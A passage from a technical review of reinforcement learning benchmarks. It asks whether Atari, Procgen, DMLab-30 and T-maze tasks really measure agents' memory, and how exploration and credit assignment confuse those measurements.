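One could separate these effects by keeping the LSTM but resetting its state at every step, in both training and testing, so that the agent has the same number of weights but no memory. To test the suggestion about representations, one could freeze the image-processing layers of a trained recurrent agent and train a memoryless policy on top of them. If that policy recovered most of the gain, memory would not be the main source of it.

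Kapturowski and colleagues instead restricted trained agents to their k most recent steps of history at each step. They tested this in Ms. Pac-Man and in a DMLab water maze, where the agent has to find its way back to a hidden platform. In both, the score fell gradually as k decreased. The agents had therefore learned to use their memory even in Ms. Pac-Man, so better representations cannot be the full explanation.

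A further comparison shows why using memory differs from needing it. The LSTM can begin each training sequence from a blank state or from the state it was in when the agent recorded that sequence. As k decreased, agents that had trained from recorded states lost their scores faster than agents that had trained from blank ones, so they seem to have relied more on memory. In the water maze this reliance brought a higher score when the full history was available. In Ms. Pac-Man it made little difference. (Part of the contrast may have another cause: agents trained from blank states had practised starting afresh in the middle of a game, which is what the test made them do.)

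Irie, Gopalakrishnan and Schmidhuber (2023), in *Exploring the Promise and Limits of Real-Time Recurrent Learning*, made a similar comparison on five Atari games, giving every agent a stack of four screens. They trained one recurrent network with backpropagation truncated at 50 steps and another of the same design with real-time recurrent learning, which updates its gradients as the agent goes along and so does not have to truncate them.

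| Game | No recurrence | Recurrent, truncated at 50 steps | Recurrent, not truncated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 234 | 305 | 275 |
| Gravitar | 1,084 | 1,269 | 1,670 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 3,020 | 3,953 | 3,346 |
| Q*bert | 7,746 | 11,298 | 12,484 |
| Seaquest | 4,640 | 12,401 | 12,862 |

Both recurrent agents had higher average scores than the memoryless one in all five games, including Breakout, but scores varied a great deal between training runs. In Seaquest, the memoryless agent's standard deviation was 3,998. Removing the gradient truncation raised the average in three games and lowered it in two. If the gains came mainly from remembering events more than 50 steps back, removing it would probably have raised scores more consistently. The result gives little support to the idea that long-term memory improves scores in these games, but it does not rule it out, since a recurrent state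 can carry information across more steps than the gradients do.

The result was the opposite in a sixth game, Skiing. The memoryless agent quickly reached about −8,987 and stayed there, while the agent with truncated backpropagation slowly improved to a much worse score of about −17,418. The untruncated agent matched the memoryless one. In principle, a recurrent agent can do anything its memoryless counterpart can, because it can learn to ignore its internal state. When it scores lower, the cause is how it learned. The same kind of failure can hide a task's need for memory, as the Procgen results show.

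### Procgen's default levels

Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, introduced Procgen to measure generalisation. Each game generates new levels at random, so an agent can train on one set and be tested on another. They designed the games to need little memory so they could study other difficulties separately, and some games display information that the agent would otherwise have to remember. In Heist, where the player collects coloured keys to open locks, a corner of the screen shows which keys the player holds. In Plunder, a symbol shows which ships to attack. In Jumper, the player sees only part of a large world, but a compass shows the direction and distance to the carrot it is looking for.

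Cobbe and colleagues compared agents that saw a single screen, agents that saw a stack of four, and agents with an LSTM. The three generally did about equally well. The LSTM had an advantage in Jumper, perhaps because finding a route there takes longer planning, but was noticeably unstable in Leaper and Ninja. These similar results fit the intended design, although Jumper and CaveFlyer hide part of the world by default.

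Irie and colleagues found a clear benefit from recurrence in one default game, Chaser, which resembles Pac-Man. Collecting a star makes the enemies vulnerable for a short time, so it helps to know how much of that time is left. But a memory of just one or two steps might account for much of the gain, because the agents saw one screen at a time, and a single screen does not show which way an enemy is moving.

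The training comparison suggests that somewhat more is involved. The agent trained with untruncated gradients did better than one with backpropagation truncated at five steps, but no better than one truncated at 50. Connections of more than five steps therefore seem to matter for learning Chaser, while those of more than 50 add nothing measurable. A stack of four screens would have been another useful control. Either way, the gain is evidence for a fairly short memory.

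### Procgen's memory mode

Cobbe and colleagues provide a memory mode for some of the games, in which they state that agents can reliably solve levels only by using memory. The worlds are larger in all of these games. In CaveFlyer and Jumper, the level generator also keeps paths that do not lead to the goal, so the agent meets more dead ends. In Dodgeball, Miner, Maze and Heist, the agent sees only a small patch around itself. An ordinary Maze level shows the whole maze on the screen, but in memory mode the agent has to remember which corridors it has already tried.

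The Procgen paper's appendix gives the number of games with a memory mode as six but lists seven, including CoinRun. Paischer, Adler and colleagues (2022) trained agents in this mode for *History Compression via Language Models in Reinforcement Learning*, and they list six games, leaving out CoinRun. CoinRun is also the only one of the seven for which the Procgen appendix describes no change beyond a larger world.

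Irie and colleagues tested an LSTM agent on four of the games in memory mode and saw no notable benefit in CaveFlyer, Jumper or Maze, although one would expect an LSTM to help a great deal in this mode. In Dodgeball, the LSTM agent scored 12.7 and the memoryless agent 10.1, a gain of about a quarter.

Dodgeball shows how such a comparison can miss a need for memory. The player has to hit every enemy in a set of rooms and then reach a platform that unlocks. For most of a level, it only needs to dodge and throw balls. Memory becomes important at the end, when the player has to find its way back to a platform it can no longer see. Paischer and colleagues trained their agents for 25 million steps, and the memoryless agent did significantly better than the one with an LSTM. They explain that none of the agents got as far as returning to the platform. The task was therefore not memory-limited for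 these agents, even if a perfect player would need memory.

The LSTM's lead in Irie and colleagues' experiment may mean that their agents did get that far. Their main Procgen runs lasted 200 million steps, eight times as long. But they measured the Dodgeball scores on the 500 levels used in training, and it is impossible to tell from the scores alone which part of the game the extra points came from. Counting how often each agent clears all the enemies, and how often it then reaches the platform, would test this directly.

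In other games the agents had barely learned to play. Paischer and colleagues set zero on their scale to the score of an agent trained with its screen blacked out. In Jumper and Heist, both the memoryless agent and the LSTM agent scored below zero. Paischer and colleagues suggest that the varied backgrounds misled the agents, which would have needed longer training to learn to ignore them. When two agents do worse than one that sees nothing, we can't tell from the difference between their scores whether the game needs memory.

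Paischer and colleagues also tested an agent called HELM, which uses a transformer pretrained on ordinary text as its memory. The transformer's weights stay fixed, so the agent only has to learn how to use the memory, not how to store its history. HELM scored significantly higher than the memoryless agent in Heist, CaveFlyer, Miner and Maze. Irie and colleagues had found no notable gain from an LSTM in two of these, CaveFlyer and Maze. So a better memory may help even where one recurrent network does not improve on a memoryless agent.

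Even so, HELM's success does not prove that the four games need memory. HELM adds a network of 257 million weights as well as a memory, and its advantage extends to tasks that don't need memory. It beat the memoryless agent on a group of five MiniGrid tasks, most of which a memoryless policy could solve. The evidence that Procgen's memory mode requires memory comes mainly from how Cobbe and colleagues built the levels, and only secondarily from these scores.

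Results from a small maze in the same study show that comparing a memoryless agent with only one memory agent can be misleading. The agent sees the nine by nine cells around itself and loses if it bumps into a wall. After two million steps, HELM had an average return of 0.185, the memoryless agent 0.16 and the LSTM agent 0.05. Memory would appear to help slightly if the memoryless agent were compared only with HELM, but to hurt if it were compared only with the LSTM agent.

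### Levels the agent has never seen

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that an agent can face partial observability even when the screen shows everything. An agent trained on a limited number of levels does not know exactly how new levels work, and this uncertainty acts like a hidden part of the state. The comparisons above all treat the need for memory as depending on what the screen shows.

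In one of their examples, a robot has to find the otters in a zoo. A map at the entrance always shows the right enclosure, so the task is fully observable. The robot can also look through the windows, which succeeds 95% of the time. It has learned to read every map correctly in the zoos where it trained, so following the map is always best there. It may misread the map in a new zoo, and if it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, it should look through the windows instead, although that was never the best choice in training.

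To make this precise, they consider all the worlds consistent with what the agent saw in training, each with its probability. A test episode then amounts to drawing one of these worlds at random without telling the agent which. The full state consists of the world and the situation in it, but the agent observes only the situation, so this is an ordinary partially observable Markov decision process. The agent can learn about which world it is in from what happens during the episode, so the best policy generally depends on the history.

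A picture-naming game shows what there is to remember. The agent sees a picture of an item of clothing and guesses its category. If the guess is wrong, the agent loses one point and tries again with the same picture. If it is right, the episode ends. Suppose that for some unfamiliar kind of picture, the agent's top-ranked label is right 81% of the time, two others are each right 9% of the time, and a fourth is right 1% of the time.

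A policy that always gives the most likely label repeats its mistake forever on 19% of these pictures. A memoryless policy can avoid this by guessing at random. Ghosh and colleagues show that it should choose each label with a probability proportional to the square root of its chance of being right, which here gives 56%, 19%, 19% and 6%. It then makes 1.56 wrong guesses on average. An agent that remembers its earlier guesses can try the labels from most to least likely, and averages only 0.3 wrong guesses.

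Training would not teach an agent to rule out its earlier wrong guesses, because once it knows all the training pictures, it names each one correctly at the first attempt and has no mistakes to remember. When Ghosh and colleagues trained a DQN on the game, it learned to repeat a single guess. They compared it with a version that guessed at random after a first mistake and with one that worked by elimination. All three did equally well on the training pictures, but the DQN did worse than the other two on new ones.

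The memory needed here is usually short, and a stack of the last few steps would be enough if it included the agent's own guesses. The argument still complicates the Procgen results. A recurrent agent may do better on unseen levels because it can detect that its first approach has failed, even in a game where the screen shows everything. An agent trained and tested on the same levels, however, can store their layouts in its weights, which persist between episodes. The game may then seem not to require memory, even though a new level would.

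Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels, much as Atari games present the same content every time. In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels, but when the levels came in random order, the agents showed that they had learned almost nothing general. In other experiments, agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels before they performed as well on unfamiliar levels as on familiar ones. The number of training levels therefore affects how much an agent has to work out during an episode. Irie and colleagues trained on 500 levels, while Paischer and colleagues drew from the full range, so their agents did not face quite the same problem even in the same game and mode.

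Ghosh and colleagues also ran experiments on four Procgen games, but these do not test whether memory helps, because the policy they proposed has none. They trained four policies on overlapping selections from 200 levels and combined them into one that considers any action favoured by at least one of the four. On unseen levels, the combined policy did better than a standard agent in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball and about equally well in BigFish. This result supports the claim that agents should allow for their uncertainty about new levels, but the claim that the best way to do so involves memory rests on the mathematics.

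### Use in 2025 and 2026

Atari and Procgen remain general benchmarks for learning and generalisation. Procgen's memory mode is still easy to run, since it is a listed option in the documentation of EnvPool, a library that runs many copies of an environment in parallel. Another listed option draws velocity information on the screen, so an agent would not need even a short memory to infer movement. The recent memory studies discussed earlier mostly use purpose-built tasks instead, in which the experimenter can change what the agent has to remember without changing the rest of the task.

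## DMLab: memory tasks mixed with exploration and vision

In Atari and Procgen games, the agent can usually see everything that matters. In DMLab-30, a set of thirty tasks in simulated 3D worlds, the agent sees only what is in front of it, and several tasks reward it for using something it saw earlier. DMLab-30 is therefore a more promising test of memory, but its scores also depend on how well an agent sees, moves and searches.

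DMLab deliberately mixes memory with other skills. *DeepMind Lab* (2016) introduced the platform, a first-person environment built on the engine of the shooting game Quake III Arena, for research on general intelligence. An agent has to learn vision, movement, navigation and planning from the pixels on its screen. *IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) added DMLab-30, a set of thirty tasks, and a training system, also called IMPALA, in which many copies of an agent play in parallel and send their experience to a central learner. Some of the tasks involve following written instructions, crossing natural-looking terrain or playing laser tag. One agent often trains on all thirty and has to work out which task it is in.

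### Two of the thirty tasks

In rooms_select_nonmatching_object, the agent starts in a small room with a teleport pad and an object it cannot reach. Stepping on the pad earns one point and takes the agent to a second room with two objects, one of which matches the object in the first room. The agent earns 10 points for touching the non-matching object and loses 10 for touching the matching one. It then returns to the first room for another round.

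The agent has to remember only one object, and only until it chooses in the second room. It must also recognize objects from different angles, steer towards them, and discover that the reward depends on something in the previous room. If it chooses at random, its gains and losses from the objects cancel out on average, so it scores about 6 points over six rounds, all from the pad, compared with 66 if every choice is correct.

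The other task, rooms_watermaze, resembles an experiment in which rodents swim to a platform hidden under water. *Towards Human-Like RL* (2023) says that the agent first has to search for a hidden platform. When the agent finds it, the environment gives a reward and moves the agent elsewhere. The platform stays in place, so an agent that remembers the location can go straight back.

### Memory levels and reactive levels

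*Stabilizing Transformers for Reinforcement Learning* (Parisotto, Song et al., 2019) divides DMLab-30 into eight memory levels and 22 reactive levels, where memory matters less. The memory levels are the two tasks above and six in which the agent searches a maze for goals or objects. The reactive levels include laser tag and the language tasks.

They compared an LSTM with their Gated Transformer-XL, which can draw on several thousand past steps. After 10 billion training steps, the transformer's mean human-normalised score across all thirty levels was 117.6%, and the LSTM's was 99.3%. They report separate results for the memory and reactive levels only as learning curves, without final figures. The curves show the transformer far ahead on the memory levels and slightly ahead on the reactive ones.

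One would expect this if memory limited the LSTM's score. But the transformer also had 66.4 million weights, compared with 9.25 million for the LSTM. A smaller transformer with 22.4 million weights scored 111.5%, keeping about two thirds of the lead, but it was still more than twice the size of the LSTM.

Parisotto and colleagues also found that a long memory is of little use if the network is hard to train. A standard transformer with the same memory window scored 5.0%, barely better than random play. Moving one normalisation step within each layer raised the score to 107.0%, without changing the window or the number of weights. They think the new arrangement helps because the agent starts out nearly memoryless and can learn simple behaviours, such as walking, before it learns to remember where it has been.

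The division into groups is also imperfect. The reactive group includes Arbitrary Visuomotor Mapping, in which the agent sees a series of images and has to look in the direction paired with each one. The screen shows the direction only the first time an image appears, so the agent has to remember it. In *Generalization of Reinforcement Learners with Working and Episodic Memory*, Fortunato, Tan and colleagues (2019) tested a version of this task with a maximum score of 50. An LSTM agent scored 33.4, and the same agent with an additional memory store scored 50.0. Memory therefore limits some LSTM agents on at least one "reactive" level, and part of the transformer's slight lead on that group may also come from memory.

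An average over all thirty levels can completely hide such differences. If a new agent gained 15 points on each memory level and lost 6 on each reactive level, its mean score would fall slightly, because there are nearly three times as many reactive levels.

### Large differences between agents with an LSTM

All four agents in this table have the same type of memory, an LSTM, but their scores on the nonmatching-object task differ widely.

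| Agent | Frames of training | Score |
|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 10 billion | 2.3 |
| R2D2+ | 10 billion | 63.6 |
| IMPALA | 1 billion | 7.3 |
| IMPALA, re-run with an improved action set | 10 billion | 39.0 |

Kapturowski and colleagues also tested R2D2+, a variant of R2D2 that differs in its vision network, in how it clips rewards (limits their size during training), and in how often it updates the copy of the network that supplies its learning targets. Because all three changed together, it is unclear from the scores which mattered most, but each could plausibly help. A better vision network makes it easier to recognise an object seen in another room. Clipping can help an agent that has not yet learned the rule, which gains nothing on average by touching objects. If clipping shrinks penalties more than rewards, guessing becomes worthwhile during training, and the agent keeps trying objects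 until it learns the rule.

The scores of 2.3 and 7.3 are about what an agent would earn by using the pad and then guessing, while 63.6 is close to the value of six correct rounds. R2D2+ shows that an LSTM can remember the object, though someone who saw only the R2D2 score might conclude otherwise.

IMPALA's score rose more than fivefold with ten times as much training and a better choice of actions. The platform allows turns of almost any size, and researchers have to select a few for the agent. Their choice matters because an agent that can only make large turns may remember the right object and still have trouble walking up to it. Parisotto and colleagues used a set of fifteen actions, including small and large turns.

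Vision also affects scores across the whole suite. Espeholt and colleagues compared two networks with LSTMs, one with two convolutional layers for processing images and the other with fifteen. The mean human-normalised score, capped at 100% per task, was 37.1% with the shallow network and 46.5% with the deep one.

### Longer gradients in the water maze

Irie and colleagues found a gain in the water maze that is easier to connect with memory. Their agent scored 45.6 when they trained it with truncated backpropagation and 54.8 with real-time recurrent learning, which does not truncate the gradients. Both agents had the same kind of recurrent network, so a larger memory cannot explain the difference. The truncated agent therefore had trouble at least partly with learning what to store.

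Real-time recurrent learning usually requires too much computation for such experiments. It tracks how every weight has affected every unit's state, and for an ordinary recurrent network with N units, the computation per step grows as N⁴. Irie and colleagues reduced this to N² by using an LSTM in which each unit's state depends on its own previous value but not on those of the other units. With 500 units, this cuts the computation from roughly 60 billion operations per step to 250,000. The simpler network cannot represent everything that a full LSTM can, but it matched or beat IMPALA and R2D2 on this task and the nonmatching-object task with less than an eighth of their training.

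A score can rise by a fifth without any improvement in memory. Espeholt and colleagues trained agents on the same water maze with different corrections for changes in the policy since the agent collected its experience. The score was 40.3 with no correction and 51.8 with the best one, an improvement of more than a quarter that has nothing to do with memory. When the agents also learned from older, stored experience, scores ranged from 30.4 to 54.7. Irie and colleagues' result is informative because they changed how far back the gradients reached and kept the network the same. Comparing their score of 54.8 with that of another published agent would be much less informative.

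### Does DMLab-30 test memory?

Kapturowski and colleagues hold that an agent needs long-term memory to achieve reasonable scores on DMLab-30. In *Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes*, Pasukonis, Lillicrap and Hafner (2022) object to using DMLab as a memory benchmark, arguing that memory rarely limits an agent's performance in DMLab and many other partially observable benchmarks. They add that R2D2 and IMPALA have largely solved the eight memory levels, and that a visible skyline makes it trivial for an agent to work out where it is.

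These positions are largely compatible, because a task can require memory even if memory isn't what limits a given agent's score. On the nonmatching-object task, an agent with no record of the first room can only guess. But once an agent has an LSTM, its score may depend mainly on vision and training, as it did for R2D2 and R2D2+. Kapturowski and colleagues' test also fits both views. By restricting a trained agent's history, they showed that the agent was using its memory in the water maze, but not that a better memory would have raised its score.

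An agent that can orient itself by the skyline does not have to keep track of its own movements. It still has to remember where the platform was relative to the skyline, because nothing on the screen marks the location.

The transformer's large lead on the memory levels is harder to reconcile with Pasukonis and colleagues' view, because it suggests that better memory could still improve on an LSTM. Some of that lead may lie above human level. Capping each level's score at 100% of human performance shrinks the transformer's advantage over all thirty levels from 18.3 percentage points to 5.1, so nearly three quarters of that advantage comes from scores above human level. A level that is "solved" by human standards can still reward better memory, because an agent that already finds the platform more often than a person can learn to find it even more often.

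Kapturowski and colleagues are right that several of the levels require memory, but their claim is too broad for a suite with so many reactive tasks. A higher average on DMLab-30 is weak evidence of better memory, as Pasukonis and colleagues argue. Researchers have to establish for each agent whether memory limits its score on a particular level.

### When an agent cannot find what it should remember

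An agent that explores poorly may never see the information it needs, such as a safe's code in a drawer it never opens. It may also see the information but never reach the reward, so it cannot show what it remembers and training does not reinforce remembering it. Or it may find everything but spend so long searching that it has little time left to use its memory.

Suppose an agent must choose between two doors after passing a sign that it may or may not notice. If it notices the sign with probability p, then remembers it well enough to choose correctly with probability m, and otherwise guesses, its success rate is

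p × m + (1 − p) × 0.5.

An agent with perfect memory succeeds 55% of the time if it notices the sign only 10% of the time. An agent with a much worse memory does better, succeeding 60% of the time, if it always notices the sign.

Search time can reverse a ranking in the same way. Suppose a water-maze episode lasts 180 seconds. One agent takes 120 seconds to find the platform and 10 seconds for each return, so it reaches the platform seven times. Another takes 20 seconds for the first search and 20 for each return, so it reaches the platform nine times. The second agent scores higher, but its returns are no faster than its first search, so they show no sign of memory.

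Fortunato and colleagues built a suite of thirteen memory tasks that includes an almost direct test of this problem. In Spot the Difference, the agent walks from one room to another through a corridor, where gates can hold it for a set time. Each room has two coloured blocks, and the agent must identify which one changed colour. In the basic version, it can leave the first room without looking at the blocks. In the passive version, the blocks stand next to the corridor entrance, so it always sees them.

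| Agent | Basic version | Passive version |
|---|---|---|
| No recurrence | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| LSTM | 0.46 | 0.95 |
| LSTM with a memory store | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| LSTM with a memory store and a prediction task | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Human | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the basic version, the LSTM agent does no better than the agent without recurrence, and both score close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The passive version shows that the LSTM can retain the colours through the corridor. In a held-out test with new colours and a 15-second delay, longer than any in training, it still scores 0.84.

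Adding a memory store, which saves the network's earlier states and retrieves those most similar to the present one, made almost no difference to the LSTM's score in the basic version. The score rose only when the agent was also trained to predict what it would see next, which encourages the network to represent its surroundings. This suggests that a lack of storage was not the obstacle. The basic and passive versions are harder to compare because Fortunato and colleagues chose the better of two discount factors for each, 0.99 for the basic version and 0.999 for the passive one. The higher factor may have helped in the passive version, but 0.99 did not make the basic version impossible, since the agent with the prediction task reached 0.90 with it. Counting how often each agent looked at the blocks before leaving would help show what the obstacle was.

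### Goals in unfamiliar places

Fortunato and colleagues also tested their agents on held-out levels, which differ from the training levels in size and in details such as colours or locations. The medium levels are between the small and large training levels in size, and the extra-large ones are larger than both. The agent with the memory store and the prediction task averaged a human-normalised score of 92.9% in training, but only 56.2% on the medium levels and 52.6% on the extra-large ones.

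In the navigation tasks, exploration is at least as likely a cause of this drop as a failure of memory to generalise. As in the water maze, the agent finds a goal, reappears at a random location and has to return to the goal.

| Task | Player | Training | Medium | Extra-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible goal among buildings | LSTM | 28.7 | 11.4 | 2.7 |
| | Human | 23.6 | 23.5 | 14.3 |
| Invisible goal among buildings | LSTM | 27.2 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
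| | Human | 17.4 | 12.4 | 4.9 |
| Invisible goal in an empty arena | LSTM | 7.6 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| | Human | 4.9 | 1.7 | 0.3 |

The medium arena measures 15 by 15 units, between the training sizes of 10 by 10 and 20 by 20, so size alone cannot explain why the LSTM agent's score with an invisible goal among buildings fell from 27.2 to 2.0. The goal was always in the northwest or southeast quarter of the arena in training, but in one of the other two quarters in the held-out levels. The agent had probably learned to search only where goals used to be, since it kept about 40% of its score when the goal was visible, compared with 7% when it was invisible.

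On the medium level of the empty arena, the LSTM agent did no better than an agent moving at random, which scored 0.15. Even people had trouble with the extra-large arena, averaging 0.3 over ten attempts with a standard error of 0.3. One attempt worth three points and nine worth nothing would produce these figures. A low score here is weak evidence about how well people or agents remember a goal once they have found it.

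A better measure is how long an agent takes on each successive trip within an episode. Fortunato and colleagues recorded this while the agent with the memory store and the prediction task searched for an invisible goal among buildings. Its trips became shorter as the episode went on, which a slow first search cannot explain. A designer could also start each episode at the goal and then move the agent away, so that every agent has seen the location once.

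Sometimes, however, exploration itself depends on memory. Parisotto and colleagues also used a task called Numpad, in which a simulated robot must discover a secret sequence by moving over numbered pads. A correct pad lights up, and a wrong one clears the sequence so that the robot must start again. A two-by-two grid has 24 possible sequences that use each pad once. A robot that remembers its mistakes can find the right one after three wrong presses on average, while one that tries the pads in random order succeeds once in 24 attempts. The transformer solved this version almost immediately, but the LSTM did badly even on this small grid. Making the search easier in such a task would also remove much of the need for memory.

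### Distant starts and small amounts of information

Pasukonis and colleagues criticise Fortunato and colleagues' suite because agents start far from the goal, so differences in exploration affect the scores. In their own Memory Maze, random layouts sometimes place the agent near its target, giving it an easy first reward to learn from. The results for Spot the Difference and the navigation tasks support this criticism, although the passive version shows that a small change to the layout can remove much of the problem.

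They also object that the tasks tend to require little memory capacity: one bit in those that resemble T-mazes and one location in those that resemble the water maze. An agent could do well on these and still be unable to remember a floor plan. The objection applies less to Arbitrary Visuomotor Mapping, where the agent must remember a growing list of images and directions over 50 trials, or to Continuous Recognition, where it must say whether it has seen each image before. These two tasks also require no searching, because the images appear directly in front of the agent.

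A human-normalised score can make an agent's memory look better than it is, even in a task that requires no searching. In Change Detection, another task in the suite, the agent sees two patterns separated by a delay and indicates whether they differ. An agent without recurrence scored 26.4 and people scored 47.6, which gives the agent a human-normalised score of about 55%. But this agent cannot remember the first pattern and is right only about half the time. Guessing raises the score because the zero point is an agent that moves at random and hardly ever gives an answer. The LSTM agent also scored 26.4, so its 55% is not evidence of memory either.

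## Separating memory from credit assignment with T-mazes

An agent can fail a DMLab memory task because it sees, steers or searches badly. A T-maze removes most of these explanations because it is just a corridor with a cue at one end and a choice at the other. Even there, an agent may fail because it never learned which of its actions led to the reward, although its network could have remembered the cue. Researchers have built several T-mazes to distinguish this failure of credit assignment from a failure of memory.

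### Bakker's T-maze

*Reinforcement Learning with Long Short-Term Memory* (Bakker, 2001) used a T-maze to test whether an LSTM could help an agent connect events that are far apart in time. A sign at the start shows whether the goal lies north or south of the junction at the far end. The rest of the corridor looks the same in both cases. A correct turn earns a reward of 4, while a wrong turn or a step spent standing still earns −0.1. Bakker varied the corridor's length from 5 to 70 and trained ten agents at each length. All ten LSTM agents succeeded at lengths up to 50, but fewer succeeded in longer corridors.

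Bakker also tested a table-based agent with a single memory bit that it could switch on and off. One bit is enough memory for the task, yet this agent did worst. Bakker argues that it gets little guidance on when to set the bit because it does not calculate how earlier events affected its performance.

The walk to the junction also poses a credit assignment problem, because a backward step carries no penalty beyond the lost time. Bakker used a discount factor of 0.98. In a corridor of length 70, the 4-point reward has a discounted value of about 0.97 at the start, or 0.93 if the agent wastes two steps. This difference of 0.04 appears only when the episode ends.

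The agent also doesn't get to practise on shorter delays. It wanders at first, so the time between sign and junction is longer than necessary and varies between episodes. Bakker calls the exploration method crucial. A separate network predicted where the agent's value estimates were most wrong, and the agent explored more in those places, mostly at the junction and little in the corridor. The limit of 50 therefore reflects the exploration method as well as the LSTM.

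One control is to leave the sign visible. Tao and colleagues' benchmark includes Bakker's maze with a corridor length of 10, along with a version whose observations always show which way the goal lies. The corridor and rewards are the same in both, so an agent that fails the second version has some problem other than memory.

### Varying the two separately in bsuite

*Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019) takes the separation further with bsuite, a set of small experiments that each target one ability. Its memory length test removes the walking from the T-maze. The agent sees a cue of +1 or −1 at the first step and only a clock after that. Only its last action has any effect, and that action must match the cue. In the umbrella test, by contrast, the agent's first choice decides the final reward, and random rewards unrelated to its actions arrive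 in between. Both tests run at lengths from 1 to 100. Another test fixes the delay at two steps and increases the number of bits to remember from 1 to 100.

The suite's example agents show that the tests measure different things. DQN, which had no memory, did quite well on the credit assignment tests and extremely badly on the memory tests. An agent with a recurrent network generally did worse than DQN on everything except memory.

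On the memory length test, the recurrent agent did well up to 30 steps and was close to random beyond that. Osband and colleagues attributed the cutoff to training the agent with backpropagation over 30 steps.

Ni and colleagues chose not to use the memory length test because the agent's actions cannot change what it observes. Supervised learning from labelled examples could therefore solve the test without reinforcement learning. They wanted a maze where the agent has to act at every step but each mistake is immediately apparent.

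### The passive and active mazes in five steps

In the Passive T-Maze, the agent starts at the cue. In a five-step episode, the junction is four cells to the right. After each of the first four steps, the agent loses 1/4 of a point if it has fallen behind a pace of one cell per step. At step 5, it earns 1 point for entering the correct arm and nothing otherwise.

In the Active T-Maze, the agent starts one cell to the right of the cue and cannot see it from there. The junction is three cells from the cue. The first step carries no penalty. On each of steps 2 to 4, the agent loses 1/3 of a point if it is behind where it would be had it gone to the cue first.

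| Step | Best action, passive maze | Reward | Best action, active maze | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the cue and move right | 0 | Move left to the cue | 0 |
| 2 | Move right | 0 | Read the cue and move right | 0 |
| 3 | Move right | 0 | Move right | 0 |
| 4 | Move right to the junction | 0 | Move right to the junction | 0 |
| 5 | Enter the correct arm | 1 | Enter the correct arm | 1 |

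The best return is 1.0 in both mazes. An agent that walks correctly but does not know the cue has to guess at the junction, so it averages 0.5.

In the passive maze, an agent that fails to move right at step 1 can never catch up. It loses 1/4 of a point at each of the first four steps, is one cell short of the junction when it should be turning, and ends with a total reward of −1. Because the first penalty comes immediately, moving right is better than any other action over a single step. Entering the correct arm at the end is also the best action over a single step, so the credit assignment length is 1.

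In the active maze, an agent that first moves left sees the cue and follows the table, while one that first moves right reaches the junction early, waits there and guesses. Their total rewards are equal through the first four steps because neither has gained or lost anything. After the fifth step, the first agent has 1.0 and the second has an average of 0.5. The credit assignment length is therefore 5, and in a maze of T steps it is T. Moving the cue by one cell hardly changes how long the agent must remember it, but the benefit of the first step now doesn't appear in the reward until the last step.

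### What LSTMs and transformers learned

Ni and colleagues trained agents on both mazes with a variant of DQN. Some agents used an LSTM and others a small GPT-2-style transformer, both with a hidden state of size 128. They tried one, two and four layers and reported the best choice. Both networks trained on whole episodes, so a cutoff like the one in bsuite cannot explain a failure here. Each result is an average over ten random seeds.

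In the passive maze, the transformer agents consistently succeeded at every length from 50 to 1,500 steps. The LSTM agents began to falter at 250 steps, where their average return fell below 0.5. In the active maze, both failed at 250 steps, though the transformers did better than the LSTMs at around 100. Adding a second layer helped the transformers a great deal at lengths up to 100, but four layers did no better than two.

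Ni and colleagues conclude that transformers improve long-term memory but not long-term credit assignment. They attribute the transformer's failure in the 250-step active maze to credit assignment because it can already do the other two things the task requires. It can remember a cue for 250 steps, since it managed 1,500 in the passive maze, and it can reach the junction, since its returns in the active maze were above 0.

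There is good reason to expect this, because an agent of this type learns the value of its first step from its estimate of the value of the second, and so on to the end of the episode. A transformer can attend directly to a distant past observation, but this does not shorten the chain of estimates linking an early step to a distant reward. *AMAGO* (2023), which describes another transformer-based agent, makes the same point and reports no significant improvement in the active maze.

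The LSTM and transformer agents both failed the active maze, and the LSTMs were weaker at medium lengths. Later summaries can obscure this, such as the one in *Beyond Sliding Windows* (2025), which describes LSTMs as struggling with memory and transformers as struggling with credit assignment.

### Other reasons for the failures

Forgetting the cue does not fully explain why the LSTM agents failed in the passive maze. An agent that forgot the cue but walked straight to the junction would average 0.5. The LSTM agents averaged less, so some of them must have made mistakes in the corridor, where the right action is always the same and needs no memory.

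The forgetting itself may also be a failure to learn. With a credit assignment length of 1, the agent quickly finds out whether its *actions* were good, but its network still has to learn that storing the cue at step 1 would have improved the choice at step T. The passive maze therefore still poses a long-range learning problem, which grows with the length of the corridor. In an LSTM, the gradient from the last step has to pass back through every step in between to reach the cue, while a transformer's attention links the two steps directly.

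A comparison by Cherepanov and colleagues supports this explanation. They trained an LSTM on a version of the passive maze by imitation, showing it the correct action at each step, so it had no reward to trace back. It did well in corridors of up to 150 steps, less well at 300, and collapsed at 600 and 900. The LSTM had trouble at about the same length as in the experiment by Ni and colleagues, even though reinforcement learning was no longer involved. (The networks and observations differed, so the match in length may be partly a coincidence.)

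The argument by elimination is also weaker than it looks for the active maze, because it rules out exploration too quickly. Ni and colleagues say their mazes need little exploration because the penalties guide the agent to the junction. But the penalties do not guide it to the cue, and early in training they may even steer it away. An agent that moves right first gets two cells ahead of the required pace and can waste two steps without penalty, while one that moves left first has no margin. Moving right first therefore reduces the agent's penalties while it is still making frequent mistakes.

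The agent may get few chances to correct this. In the 500-step version, training lasted 4,000 episodes. Over the first tenth of training, the rate of random actions fell to 1 in 500, and a quarter of random actions are left moves. An agent that had not learned to move left first by then would do so by chance about once in 2,000 episodes, or roughly twice in the rest of its training. It would hardly ever see the cue, so its network would also get almost no practice remembering it.

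The discount factor adds to the difficulty. Ni and colleagues set it to 0.99, which makes the final point worth about 0.08 at the first step of a 250-step episode. Seeing the cue raises the chance of earning that point from one half to one, so a left move is worth only about 0.04 more than a right move. At 500 steps the advantage is 0.003, which errors in the network's estimates could easily exceed. Such a small, late difference is part of why long-term credit assignment is difficult, but a higher discount factor would enlarge it without any change to the network.

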